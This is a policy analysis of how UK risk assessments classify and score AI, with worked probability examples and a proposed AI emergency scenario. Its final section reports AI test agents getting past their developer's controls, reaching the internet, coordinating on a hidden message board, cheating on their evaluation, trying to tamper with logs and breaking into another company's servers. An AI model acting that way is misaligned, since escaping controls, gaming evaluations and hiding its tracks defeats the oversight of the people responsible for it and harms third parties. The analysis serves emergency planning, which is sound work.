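In the four-page AI chapter, officials define AI as machines that perform cognitive functions such as learning, reasoning and problem-solving. They focus on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, and identify three enduring challenges: progress that outpaces safety measures, misuse, and disruption to society and the economy.

The chapter's evidence begins with the computing power used to train AI models. According to the chapter, this doubles every three to four months, which would be an eightfold to sixteenfold increase each year. The figure comes from a 2023 government review, so it was already two years old when the CRA appeared. It is the chapter's only statistic about AI's development or effects, and it measures the technology's growth rather than the harm it does.

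The officials list many kinds of harm. Models trained on biased data can produce unfair decisions, and a lack of diversity among developers may make this worse. Attackers can insert harmful material into training data to distort a model's output, a technique known as data poisoning. Using personal data in training raises concerns about privacy and copyright. Criminals can use generative AI for fraud and to produce child sexual abuse material, and it may enable less skilled attackers to carry out cyber attacks. The officials also mention greater global inequality and higher energy consumption.

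Officials think businesses may use frontier AI to assist workers more than to replace them, but warn that automation could reduce income tax receipts if fewer people have jobs. They consider repetitive roles in finance and insurance especially exposed. The chapters on AI and skills shortages do not quite agree about when jobs will be lost. The AI chapter lists job displacement among the longer-term uncertainties, along with the possibility that AI makes some roles easier to enter because they need less skill. The skills chapter describes the gradual replacement of accountants, software coders and analysts as a short-term trajectory, and cites a forecast that automation will affect up to a third of UK jobs.

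In the short term, disinformation made with AI could also increase mistrust of government, the media and technology companies, especially among people who have lost their jobs. Easier access to AI, particularly open-source models that anyone can download, could help less sophisticated attackers. In the longer term, officials worry about an arms race in which countries seek economic and military advantage and find it harder to agree on how to prevent misuse.

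A diagram connects AI to seven other risks, two of them on the acute register:

| Connected risk | Type | What AI might do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attack | Acute | Help someone design a biological weapon |
| Cyber attack | Acute | Make attacks more sophisticated |
| Serious and organised crime | Chronic | Make gangs more effective and harder to detect |
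| Fraud and illicit finance | Chronic | Produce more convincing lies on a larger scale |
| Disinformation and misinformation | Chronic | Make false content more believable |
| Disproportionate impact on vulnerable people | Chronic | Cause harm through biased data, and increase inequality through job losses |
| Dominance of global technology companies | Chronic | Concentrate more power in the companies that own the leading tools |

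Each connection is described in a sentence about what could happen, with no indication of to what extent. The gravest connection in the chapter, about biological weapons, appears only in the diagram. Loss of control does not appear at all. The closest reference is the definition's phrase about progress outpacing safety measures, which the officials do not develop.

The chapter gives three examples of mitigations. The AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models and advises policymakers. The NHS AI Lab brought health services, universities and technology companies together, and the Laboratory for AI Security Research, announced in 2024, links universities, intelligence agencies and industry. All three do research, testing or coordination, and none is a plan for what to do if something goes wrong, which the acute register would require. The CRA describes its mitigations as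 examples that may not represent current government policy.

### What the 2026 register changed

The UK government kept AI in the chronic class in July 2026. Its guide to the new register lists the "evolving impact of artificial intelligence" with climate change and antimicrobial resistance as a standard example of a chronic risk, and refers readers to the CRA for the method. The government also requires risk owners to show how chronic risks affect acute ones. None of the new entries it announced is an AI scenario, although the Cabinet Office presented the new cyber risks as a response to AI becoming more sophisticated and widespread.

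The definition of a chronic risk has become slightly narrower since 2023. Officials wrote then that chronic risks "generally, but not always" develop over a longer period, which left room for a continuous risk that moves quickly. The 2026 definition describes gradual erosion over many years and makes no such exception. The difference hardly matters for climate change, but it matters for AI because ministers have begun to say that AI could change very fast.

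### What the chronic label captures

The strongest argument for classifying AI as a chronic risk is that much of the harm builds up gradually, without a distinct event. Suppose that AI reduces income tax receipts a little each year as companies automate more work. After ten years the government might have much less money for hospitals, but at no point could anyone have declared an emergency. The same is true of biased decisions spread over thousands of applicants, or of a few companies slowly gaining control of the tools that everyone else uses. A register limited to acute risks would miss all of these.

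Classifying AI as a chronic risk also directs officials towards long-term policy, such as retraining workers. Unlike the grid, the CRA has space for the benefits of acting. Officials note, for example, that safe use of AI could improve medical diagnosis and help to detect illegal material online. A department needs to weigh such benefits against the risks when deciding how strictly to control a technology, but not when preparing for a flood.

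Another argument for leaving out scores is that a single score for AI would be falsely precise, because it would combine harms as different as fraud and biological weapons.

This argument is sound for AI as a whole but weaker for particular AI harms. Infosecurity Magazine reported wide ranges for the digital outage scenario, which suggests that officials will score something very uncertain once they have an event to describe. So AI is off the grid because it lacks such an event. Where a particular AI harm has one, uncertainty alone is a weak reason to leave it unscored.

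### What it leaves out

The UK's published assessments give AI no likelihood, impact score, worst case or position on the grid. A planner can compare an attack on a data centre with a heatwave, because officials have scored both, but cannot compare either with AI. A local forum that builds its own register from the national scores has none to import for AI, and a finance ministry dividing a resilience budget has no AI figure to compare with the cost of flood defences. People may take the missing scores as a sign that AI matters less than the scored risks, although the government has never claimed that.

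The lack of a worst-case scenario is probably the greater loss. A reasonable worst-case scenario requires its owner to give numbers, which experts can then dispute. The CRA's method doesn't require anyone to specify how great the danger is. The statement that frontier AI may help someone design a biological weapon is much harder to dispute, because it is compatible with almost any amount of danger.

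Timing is another weakness. Officials update entries in the acute register as evidence changes, but the CRA is a "snapshot in time", and the government has promised a new edition only before the end of the current Parliament. Under UK law that could be as late as July 2029, four years after the first. At the growth rate cited in the chapter, the computing power used to train AI models would double 12 to 16 times in that time, an increase of at least 4,000-fold. The rate probably won't hold that long, but even much slower growth would leave the chapter badly out of date.

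A snapshot is less of a problem for a risk that changes slowly. The UK's average temperature will not be very different in four years, so the chapter on climate change should still be mostly accurate then. The government's own statements suggest that AI may change faster. In March 2026 Kanishka Narayan, a minister in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, told an MP that the government's long-term approach to emerging AI risks included the possibility of very rapid progress, with transformative effects on society and national security.

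Prime Minister Andy Burnham went further in November, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). He told a committee of MPs that the AI Security Institute believed, without being certain, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. He also said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human involvement, had come a lot closer in recent months. The phrase "tipping point" suggests sudden change, which seems at odds with classifying AI as a chronic risk that gradually erodes a way of life over many years.

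The two can be reconciled if "chronic" refers to how the government manages AI, through continuous attention and policy, rather than to how fast the harm arrives. Narayan's answer and the looser 2023 definition both fit this reading, which would also explain why the government has kept the label even as ministers have grown more alarmed. But the CRA would then need updating more than once per Parliament, because it is difficult to pay continuous attention to a fast-moving subject with so few assessments.

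Burnham also disclosed that attackers had used AI tools in a cyber attack that forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take some services offline. The case partly supports the present classification, because cyber attacks are already on the acute register and the department could respond without an entry for AI. It does not support the classification for events that have no equivalent on the register.

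### The critics of 2023 and the replies

The most detailed criticism came in *Response to the National Risk Register 2023* (2023) by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank that works on extreme risks. CLTR praised the new edition's openness and welcomed the planned central team for AI risks, but objected that AI was missing from the acute risks even though the government had acknowledged that its effects were both acute and chronic. CLTR's examples of acute effects were accidents, cyber attacks, misinformation and disinformation, all of which AI could make worse.

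CLTR asked for a timely and thorough assessment of chronic risks that looked 15 to 25 years ahead and included extreme risks, without asking the government to undo the split between acute and chronic risks. It also proposed that officials assess vulnerability to acute risks as well as their likelihood, taking into account how good existing protections are and how quickly a risk develops. Considering speed would be especially useful for AI, because the chronic label obscures how fast AI risks can develop.

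The government has met some of these requests. The futures exercise extends to 20 years and beyond, roughly the horizon CLTR wanted, although the forecasts in the AI chapter have no dates. The assessment took 23 months, so it was hardly timely. Extreme risks are largely absent from the AI chapter, apart from the line about biological weapons. The chapter covers two of the three acute effects that CLTR mentioned, cyber attacks and disinformation, but not accidents. The 2026 register has a scenario for a large digital failure, but officials based it on the global IT outage that a faulty software update caused in July 2024, not on an AI failure.

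Darren Jones, then an opposition Labour MP, complained on social media that AI was "barely mentioned" in the 2023 register and that ministers "don't know what to do" about it, according to Tech Monitor. He wanted Rishi Sunak, the prime minister at the time, to set up an AI committee within the National Security Council. He also wanted the G7 countries to work with technology companies to speed up investment in AI safety.

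Jones was right about the length, since AI gets a few sentences and half a page of its own in a document of some 190 pages. His second criticism was less fair, because that half page mostly describes what ministers intended to do, such as holding the summit and setting up the central team, though these actions may not have amounted to a plan.

The government's replies at the time defended the register as a whole. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, called it the most comprehensive risk assessment the government had ever published. Matt Collins, the deputy national security adviser, emphasised its greater detail on scenarios, response and recovery. This was a reasonable defence of the register, but it did not address the treatment of AI, which had none of that detail.

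When Jarvis replied in February 2026 to the MP who asked about loss of control, he could refer to the CRA as well as the register. The CRA addresses the complaint that official assessments ignore AI, but not CLTR's main objection, because a chronic assessment, even a good one, does not contain a scenario that emergency planners can rehearse.

By July 2026 Jones was Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister, and he presented the updated register to Parliament. It still classed AI as a chronic risk and gave it no score, though AI by then had its own chapter in a separate document. This did not strictly contradict what Jones wrote in 2023, when he asked for a committee and more investment rather than an entry on the grid. He told MPs that the speed of AI's evolution demanded attention, and said in the accompanying press release that AI gave criminals new ways to carry out cyber attacks but also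 offered huge opportunities for the economy and security.

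## Recording AI as a driver of other risks

Jones's remark about criminals describes AI as worsening a risk the government already plans for. Officials can record this effect in the register without giving AI its own entry. To do so, the owner of each affected risk works out how AI changes it, adjusts the scenario or the scores, and explains the change in the entry. A planner who looks up an attack on a water company then finds one risk with a single score that takes AI into account.

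The UK already treats climate change as a driver of other risks. Climate change has no position on the grid, but the UK government writes in its 2026 guide that climate change has made extreme heat more likely. The guide also includes an estimate that climate change could raise the number of English properties at risk of flooding from 6.3 million to 8 million by 2050. Officials can allow for both effects when they score heatwaves and floods. The UK also records climate change as a chronic risk, and it uses the same combination for AI.

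### What AI can do to an existing entry

AI can make an event listed in a risk register more likely, make it more harmful, or make several events happen together. A register records the first effect well, the second with some difficulty and the third badly.

For a malicious risk, AI mainly affects the attackers' capability and the target's vulnerability, which are two of the factors behind the likelihood score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 groups can attack a water company's control systems, and that each has a 0.5% chance of succeeding within two years. If the groups act independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 9.5%. If AI tools allow ten more groups to try, that chance rises to 14%. If the tools also raise each group's chance of success to 0.7%, the overall chance rises to 19%. The risk's owner can keep the scenario and the response plan and change only the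 likelihood.

Impact is harder to adjust because the scores apply to the scenario as written. If AI lets an intruder reach more systems before anyone notices, the risk owner can keep the scenario and raise its likelihood, since an attack of that size has become easier. The owner can instead write a worse scenario, because a larger attack is now plausible enough to count as reasonable. That raises the impact score, possibly with a lower likelihood than before. Two owners could therefore record the same change in AI differently.

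AI can also raise the impact of an event that nobody intended. A water company that has replaced its night-shift engineers with an AI monitoring system may take longer to restore supplies after a power cut that disables the system. AI-generated fake messages might persuade people to stay at home during a flood evacuation.

AI could cause several events to happen together because it reduces the skilled work each attack needs, so one group can attack many targets at once. Events could also coincide because many organisations rely on the same model. Chatham House's *The UK must prioritize cybersecurity or be left dangerously exposed* (2025) warns of a "cascading cyber crisis", in which coordinated or interconnected attacks spread rapidly. No single risk owner can record this effect, because it concerns the relationship between entries. The UK government asks infrastructure operators to consider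 how their plans would work if several emergencies, such as power and water outages, happened at once. This is sensible advice, but each operator has to guess which emergencies would coincide and why.

AI reduces some risks too, so risk owners should record its net effect. According to *NCSC Annual Review*, a summary by the technology trade association techUK, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has used frontier AI to search government code for weaknesses, and the pilot found hundreds of potential problems. The agency also thinks that organisations defending themselves with AI are pulling further ahead of poorly protected ones. AI might therefore make a successful attack on a large bank less likely and one on a small council more likely, so officials can't apply the same multiplier to every cyber entry.

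### The rule for risk owners

The UK government has made part of this method compulsory. At every update of the NSRA and the public register, risk owners must provide evidence of how chronic risks "manifest in, interact with and exacerbate acute events". The guide gives AI, climate change and reliance on global supply chains as examples.

The wording covers more than drivers. A chronic risk that exacerbates an event is a driver, but one that manifests in an event could be its source. The rule would therefore also cover a failure that an AI system caused by itself, if the failure fits an entry that has an owner.

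The government does not explain in the guide what counts as evidence. An owner might meet the requirement with a percentage, a comparison of the risk with and without AI, or a sentence stating that AI could make matters worse. Some of these would be far more useful to a planner than others. The last option would repeat the main weakness of the CRA's chapter on AI, which describes connections without indicating their size.

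The rule also creates a lot of work, because 26 chronic risks and 95 register entries make 2,470 possible pairs, most of which owners will have to ignore. The CRA's impact mapping gives them a starting point, but it connects AI to only two acute risks, and the case for linking it to other entries is at least as strong. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the new entry on interference in democracy includes the deterioration of online information, the hacking and leaking of sensitive material about parties or prominent individuals, and the harassment of candidates and voters. AI could plausibly contribute to all of these.

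Consistency is also a problem because officials now reassess risks one at a time. A risk owner who updates an entry in January may assume much weaker AI tools than one who does so in October, and the two may disagree about how quickly the tools will improve over the assessment period. Their scores would then partly reflect different assumptions about AI, making it harder for planners to compare the emergencies themselves.

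Officials could reduce this problem by giving every risk owner the same assumptions about AI, much as UKHSA made common assumptions about technology and behaviour for its health scenarios. Some of the material for cyber risks already exists in the report on current AI-enabled threats and projections that the NCSC published alongside its annual review in November 2026. Owners of other entries, such as biological attack or financial failure, would need similar material from other sources.

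### The new cyber and digital entries

Five new entries in the 2026 register concern cyber attacks or dependence on digital systems. The table gives their scores, taken from Infosecurity Magazine's account of the register and the grid in the UK government's guide.

| Entry | Scenario | Period | Likelihood | Impact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber attack on data infrastructure | Attackers disrupt one or more shared data centres and copy customers' data | 2 years | 5–25% | Moderate |
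| Cyber attack on water infrastructure | Attackers use destructive malware, and a water company loses control of its systems | 2 years | 5–25% | Moderate |
| Cyber attack on police systems | Attackers compromise investigations and cut police access to intelligence | 2 years | 5–25% | Moderate |
| Digital resilience failure | IT systems fail across many sectors, as in the global outage of July 2024 | 5 years | 5–25% | Significant |
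| Disruption of data infrastructure | Data infrastructure fails nationally without an attack | 5 years | 5–25% | Significant |

The attacks would have lasting effects. After an attack on a data centre, disaster recovery could take days or weeks, but restoring the information could take years. Water and wastewater services could need several months to recover, and after the worst few days, police forces could face months of disruption.

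The entry for digital resilience failure has the widest published uncertainty of the five, and the guide's grid places it in the middle of its ranges for both likelihood and impact. It also covers simultaneous failures best, because its scenario includes communications, emergency services, transport, border control, finance and broadcasting. An AI model that many services share could cause a similar failure.

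Ministers linked the new entries to AI more clearly than the published descriptions do. Infosecurity Magazine mentions AI in its summary of only the last of the five entries. It reports that Jones told Parliament the updates were necessary because of the spread of AI and critical infrastructure's growing dependence on IT and on operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment such as pumps. In its press release, the Cabinet Office wrote that it had added the three cyber attack entries "amid" a rapid increase in AI's sophistication and spread, which leaves open whether AI was the reason.

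In the guide, officials put the new digital entries under the heading "technology and AI", but explain only how AI affects cyber attacks in general. They don't specify there or in the press release how much AI contributed to any score, so readers can't tell whether the attack on a water company would have been rated 5 to 25% likely without AI. The government also justifies that entry on the grounds that attackers have already targeted the water sector.

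The NCSC's own forecast is more specific about AI. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) reports that the NCSC thinks it "highly likely" that AI-powered malware will feature in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure by 2028. techUK gives the slightly weaker "likely". Either word would put the forecast in the register's top band, over 25%, while the attack on a water company is in the band below. The two are compatible because the forecast covers any such attack on any critical sector, however minor, while the register entry describes one severe attack on one sector. An owner cannot copy the NCSC's probability into an entry, but can use it as evidence that the number of attempts will grow.

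### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and state pensions, took some of its online services down on Friday 27 November 2026 and later confirmed that the cause was a cyber attack. The following Monday, Burnham told MPs that the speed and nature of the activity indicated that the attackers had used AI tools. IBTimes UK cautioned that this was an assessment rather than a finished forensic finding, and that the government had not named the tools. The Associated Press reported that the authorities had not identified the attackers.

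The driver method handles this case well because the response did not depend on knowing whether AI was involved. The DWP worked with the NCSC and the Government Cyber Coordination Centre to investigate the breach and restore services safely. Daily Sabah's *Cyberattack on UK's pensions department 'enabled' by AI* reports that it also brought in extra staff to answer calls. Payments continued, and the department promised not to penalise claimants who missed appointments because of the attack. A separate plan for AI-enabled attacks would have been awkward to use, since officials could not have been sure on the first day that it applied.

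Burnham told MPs that the government was "prepared for this scenario", according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules*. It is hard to know how much the register contributed to that, since a large department should have a plan for cyber attacks anyway. Payments were unaffected and there was no evidence by 30 November that anyone had taken personal data, so the harm seems smaller than in the register's cyber attack scenarios. The case is a good test of whether existing arrangements work when attackers use AI, but a weak one of whether they would work in a severe attack.

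The NCSC's description of recent attacks also supports treating AI as a driver. Since September 2026, organisations in several sectors have reported incidents involving what the agency calls "agentic offensive frameworks". These connect AI models to ordinary hacking tools, so that the models can plan steps, examine the results and adapt the next attempt. The frameworks exploited old weaknesses and did nothing that ordinary attackers could not, but they made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. If the NCSC is right, the kind of event on the register stays the same, but the likelihood assigned to it needs to change.

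Working out the new likelihood is more difficult. Burnham said that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Some of the increase may come from victims becoming more likely to mention AI, because the NCSC published guidance on these frameworks in the same month. The reports also include minor incidents, while a register entry describes a severe one.

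The annual figures are also hard to use. According to Chatham House, the NCSC classed nearly half of the incidents it handled in 2025 as nationally significant. According to techUK, it received 1,831 reports in 2026, of which 80, or about 4%, were nationally significant. The first share is probably of incidents handled and the second of reports received, so the two do not show that attacks became less serious. A risk owner who wants to raise a likelihood score because of AI has good evidence that the likelihood has risen but poor evidence of how much.

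### How small increases add up

Even when every owner estimates AI's effect correctly, the register may not show the total effect. Suppose six independent risks each have a 1.5% chance of happening within the same period, and AI doubles each chance to 3%. All six stay in the 1 to 5% band, so their likelihood scores remain at 3 and their positions on the grid don't change.

The country's chance of suffering at least one of the six emergencies is 8.7% (1 − 0.985⁶). After AI doubles each risk from 1.5% to 3%, that chance nearly doubles to 16.7% (1 − 0.97⁶), but each of the six risk owners has correctly reported that their score is the same.

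Scoring the six as a group would not solve the problem, because 8.7% and 16.7% are both in the 5 to 25% band. Officials would have to publish the percentages.

The example assumes that the six risks are independent, meaning that one event does not make the others more or less likely. That assumption is doubtful when the same technology worsens all six. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a powerful AI attack tool becomes widely available during the period, and that each event has a 21% chance of happening if it does and a 1% chance if it does not. Each risk still averages 3%, so every owner would give the same score as before, but the six events are now more likely to happen together.

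| | 1.5% each, independent | 3% each, independent | 3% each, shared cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least one event | 8.7% | 16.7% | 12.8% |
| Two or more | 0.3% | 1.2% | 3.8% |
| Three or more | under 0.01% | 0.05% | 1.1% |

The shared cause reduces the chance of at least one event, because more of the events fall in the same bad period. But it makes two or more events about three times as likely as they would be if the risks were independent, and makes three or more events over 20 times as likely. If the cause were so strong that all six events happened together or not at all, the chance of any emergency would be only 3%.

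Planners need to know about this because emergencies compete for the same help. If one department has a bad week, the NCSC can send its best people there. If attackers disable a water company, a police force and a data centre in the same week, their plans may all rely on the same specialists. Planners could not tell that from any of the three scores.

The real entries have wider bands than the example. Each of the three new cyber attack entries has a likelihood of 5 to 25% over two years. If they were independent, the chance of at least one would be between 14% and 58%, depending on where each one falls in the band. An attack that had a 6% chance before AI could become four times as likely and keep its score. For a risk that already has a likelihood above 25%, such as terrorist attacks in public places, no increase could change the score.

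The government could deal with part of this without changing the grid. Officials estimate a percentage before they choose a band, so the Cabinet Office could ask each risk owner for the percentage with and without AI, and publish the combined change. The Cabinet Office would have to correct for shared causes and overlapping effects. The result would be rough, but it would give ministers an idea of how much AI adds to the risks the country already plans for, which no published British assessment does.

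### Existing owners and missing entries

The main practical advantage of recording AI as a driver of other risks is that plans for those risks exist and every entry already has an owner. The minister Emma Hardy confirmed this arrangement for her own department in an answer on Parallel Parliament's *Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs* (2026). Local forums would also benefit, because they import the national scores, which would include the effect of AI.

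The method also avoids counting the same harm twice. If an attacker uses AI to disable a hospital's computers, officials count any resulting deaths under the cyber attack entry. A separate AI entry covering the same attack would make the country look more at risk than it is, unless officials divided the deaths between the two entries.

Most misuse of AI can be recorded as a driver of other risks, because people misuse AI to do things that governments already plan for, such as hacking, poisoning and spreading lies at elections. This also works for biological attacks, although a risk owner who knows about pathogens may need help judging what an AI model adds to the risk.

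That need for help points to the first serious weakness, which is that nobody owns AI itself. Each owner knows one sector and sees only a small part of AI's effect. No owner has a reason to notice that 20 other entries have got slightly worse, or that they would get worse together. A measure that lowers many risks a little, such as testing AI models before release, may look like poor value to each owner even if it is very good value for the country.

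Severe space weather, in which solar storms can disrupt satellites, power and communications, has its own entry on the UK's risk register and a department that coordinates the response. Yet the National Audit Office's *The UK's resilience to severe space weather* (2026) concluded that the centre of government had an incomplete understanding of how sectors planned to respond, including whether they would use specific or generic plans. Officials had done little to test those plans in exercises. The centre probably understands even less about responses to a driver that has neither an entry nor a coordinator. The comparison also suggests that giving AI an entry would not be enough to fix this.

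Burnham's response to the DWP attack went beyond any one owner's job. He asked the Cabinet Secretary, the most senior civil servant, for a rapid assessment of cyber defences across departments, and announced a Cabinet committee on AI that he would chair. These steps suggest that the prime minister saw a common problem that the separate entries would not have addressed. They do not mean that the driver method failed, since the DWP dealt with its own emergency.

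The second weakness is that the driver method can only record a harm if the register already has an entry to which an owner can attach AI's effect. The acute register has no such entry for job displacement or for the gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, so the method misses both. The CRA's chapter on AI does cover job displacement, though briefly, which is the best reason for a government to combine the driver method with a chronic entry.

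Sudden harms that no existing entry covers are a bigger problem, because the chronic entry does not provide a plan for them either. One example is an unintended intrusion by an AI agent. The closest entry is cyber attack, but officials assess cyber attacks by the attackers' intent and capability, over two years. An unintended intrusion has no attacker, and its assessment should cover five years. The owner of the cyber entry could mention such intrusions in the text, but could not properly include them in the likelihood score.

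The 2026 register gives some support to defenders of the method, who can reply that the government adds hosts when it needs them, but new entries have so far tended to follow events. The global IT outage happened in July 2024, and the corresponding entry appeared in July 2026. The water entry came after reported attacks on the water sector. A two-year delay is tolerable after a costly outage from which the country recovers, but much less so for loss of control, which has no host in the register and whose first severe case might be very hard to reverse.

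## Writing AI as an acute scenario

The UK register has no entry that officials could extend to cover loss of control of AI, so planning for it as an emergency means writing a new one. An acute entry needs an event with an identifiable start, consequences that spread, and something useful for responders to do. Before July 2026, people who wanted an AI entry had to imagine such an event. That month, a group of AI agents that one company was testing broke into another company's computers without being told to, and both companies published accounts of it.

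### The Hugging Face breach

On the weekend of 11 and 12 July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI spread through the internal systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were taking a test of hacking ability and went looking for the answers. Most of them ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

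To find out what the models could do, OpenAI had applied fewer safeguards than it does to public products. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and the agents rarely gave up. They got around the controls, improvised a message board and began to share discoveries. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93% were among the 198 unsolved ones.

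Most of the agents already had the right answers but kept going because they reasoned that the scoring system would also check how they had found them. OpenAI's version of the scoring did not check this, so several days of intrusion did not raise their scores.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 26 May | During training, an agent reaches the internet without permission |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity knocks out an internal OpenAI server, and security staff open an incident |
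| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the server and resumed tests; agents regain internet access and recreate the message board |
| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and spread across its servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing its source |
| 19 July | A security alert prompts OpenAI to investigate and start stopping the tests |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion, tells Hugging Face and discloses its role |

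Greenblatt (2026), one of three outside investigators, estimates that about 1,200 agents used the unauthorised channel between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they found a way to cheat on the whole test, then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept the cheat and tried to tamper with logs. According to OpenAI, they also divided up the work. When one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, another told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline.

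The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports more than 17,000 recorded events. The company found no evidence that the agents had tampered with the public models and datasets on its platform, though it was still checking whether they had reached customers' data.

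Hugging Face caught the intrusion within days, through a monitoring system that uses AI to sort alerts. Its staff closed the weakness, rebuilt the affected servers, replaced credentials, brought in forensic specialists and reported the matter to law enforcement. They also used AI to reconstruct the attack in hours instead of days. Safety filters on the first commercial models they tried blocked their requests because the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the staff switched to a model they could run on their own computers.

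OpenAI took longer, with its security alert coming eight days after the agents entered Hugging Face and 54 days after an agent first reached the internet. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the events from OpenAI's talk at a security conference. According to Willison, OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

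Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs of trouble. One of its teams had seen the message board and the internet access in late May. The managers who handled the server incident on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand how much it mattered.

These accounts differ in how independent they are. Hugging Face reported the damage before it knew whose agents had caused it, so it had no reason to protect OpenAI. The outside investigators came from METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they worked on OpenAI's premises for six days in total, and that OpenAI made no redactions that mattered to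 their conclusions other than those they point out.

But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked for their analysis and limited it to the period from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI is therefore the main source of evidence about the missed warnings in May and June and about what the agents did inside its network after 13 July.

### Does the breach justify an entry?

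The breach happened at an identifiable time, and a quick response helped, since Hugging Face had removed the agents from its systems before OpenAI knew they were there. It also spread in a way that an ordinary software fault does not. Agents shared what they learned, so one agent's discovery became available to hundreds of others, and the intrusion moved from OpenAI's network to at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and the cloud computing platform Modal.

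However, the breach was far too small for the register, which covers damage at a national level. No essential service stopped, and OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data or on its products. There is good evidence that agents can break into outside systems without direction, but very little about how often such an intrusion would disrupt a hospital or a power network. Officials had more evidence when they wrote the register's scenario for a cyber attack on the health service, because a real attack had already disrupted hospitals.

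The breach also only partly meets the usual definition of loss of control. The agents acted outside human control for at least eight days, but OpenAI could begin to stop them as soon as it noticed. An emergency in which the developer could not stop the agents even after noticing would be much worse, and has no precedent on this scale.

Defenders of the present register might reply that an entry for cyber attack is enough, and the victim's plans would not differ much. Hugging Face did nearly everything it would have done after a criminal intrusion, without knowing the source.

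Unlike in a criminal cyber attack, one company could have ended this attack at its source, but it did not know it needed to. Plans for cyber attacks have no step for finding the operator and asking it to shut its system down, because criminals are not expected to cooperate. With such a step, OpenAI might have stopped its agents during the first weekend. This is a reason for a separate entry, though perhaps a short one, since much of the rest of the plan already exists.

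### What the UK and China have done

Iqbal Mohamed, the independent MP for Dewsbury and Batley, asked for loss-of-control scenarios in the register nearly five months before the breach. Jarvis told him that AI was a chronic risk, but added that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology keeps its own AI risk register, which includes loss-of-control scenarios. The government can therefore no longer explain the gap in the national register by saying there is no event to describe. However, it has not published the department's scenarios, and they may not be detailed enough to score.

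The July register did not change the position. It came out on 14 July, two days after the agents spread through Hugging Face and two days before anyone announced the breach, so the register could not have taken it into account.

Officials could have added an AI scenario since then, because they now update risks individually. But after the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions in November, Burnham mainly announced a committee and a review of cyber defences, neither of which is a scenario for planners.

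China has gone a little further by mentioning AI in its national emergency response plan, though not as an emergency. The Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued the plan in February 2025, and its main text appears in the state news agency Xinhua's report *中共中央 国务院印发《国家突发事件总体应急预案》*. The plan defines an emergency as a sudden event that causes or may cause serious harm to society and requires an emergency response, and divides emergencies into natural disasters, accidents, public health events and social security events.

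AI safety appears later, in a list of things that officials must monitor, along with the weather, infectious diseases, unusual financial movements and network data security. Officials must look for early signs of anything that might cause an emergency and propose warnings. The Chinese government has therefore told them to watch for AI trouble without describing what an AI emergency would be. The breach is a good argument for such monitoring, since OpenAI had signs of trouble more than six weeks before its agents entered Hugging Face. It also shows that monitoring achieves little if the people who see the signs do not reach the people who can act on them.

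The Chinese plan would probably cover an AI agent's intrusion anyway. Its list of accidents includes cyber security incidents, and the Cyberspace Administration coordinates the response to them. Its lists are also open-ended, so officials could treat an unfamiliar AI accident as an emergency without amending the plan. But the plan does not give planners an AI scenario with numbers.

### A model entry

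The UK's published entries show roughly what an AI scenario would need, and the closest model is the Cabinet Office's *Cyber attack* entry for health and social care. In it, ransomware, which locks computers until the victim pays, infects at least half of the health and care system's computers. The whole system is affected because staff take the uninfected parts offline too. Officials base the assessment on WannaCry, a worldwide ransomware attack in 2017 that affected about 30% of NHS trusts and lasted four days before someone found a "kill switch" that halted it.

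The entry also covers variations, the capabilities responders would need, and recovery. The draft below follows the same pattern, with a separate line for the trigger. It describes AI agents entering outside systems without authorization and disrupting hospitals.

| Field | Draft entry |
| --- | --- |
| Trigger | AI agents under test reach the internet despite their developer's controls. Looking for data and computing power to finish their task, they break into a company that hosts patient records and bookings for hospitals. The emergency starts when hospitals lose those systems. |
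| Assumptions | Nobody directed the agents to enter the company's systems. About 1,200 agents work at once and share what they learn. The developer takes eight days to notice and begin stopping them. They run only on machines that the developer can switch off. |
| Scale | About 30% of NHS trusts lose the systems. The agents overload some of them, and the company disconnects the rest to contain the intrusion. Hospitals cancel appointments and divert emergency patients. The agents copy some patient data. |
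| Duration | The intrusion lasts eight days. Hospitals work on paper for three weeks. |
| Response capabilities | Extra staff for paper records; a communications team; forensic specialists with an AI model that they can run themselves; a contact at each large AI developer, available at all hours, who can stop agents and preserve logs. |
| Recovery | Hospitals restore priority services first and clear backlogs over several months. Staff check whether the agents altered any records. Investigators establish the cause before the developer resumes similar tests. |
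| Variations | A criminal directs the agents. The agents work for a business that uses the developer's product. They run on a model that anyone can download. They falsify logs. They enter a water company instead. |
| Likelihood and impact | Open |

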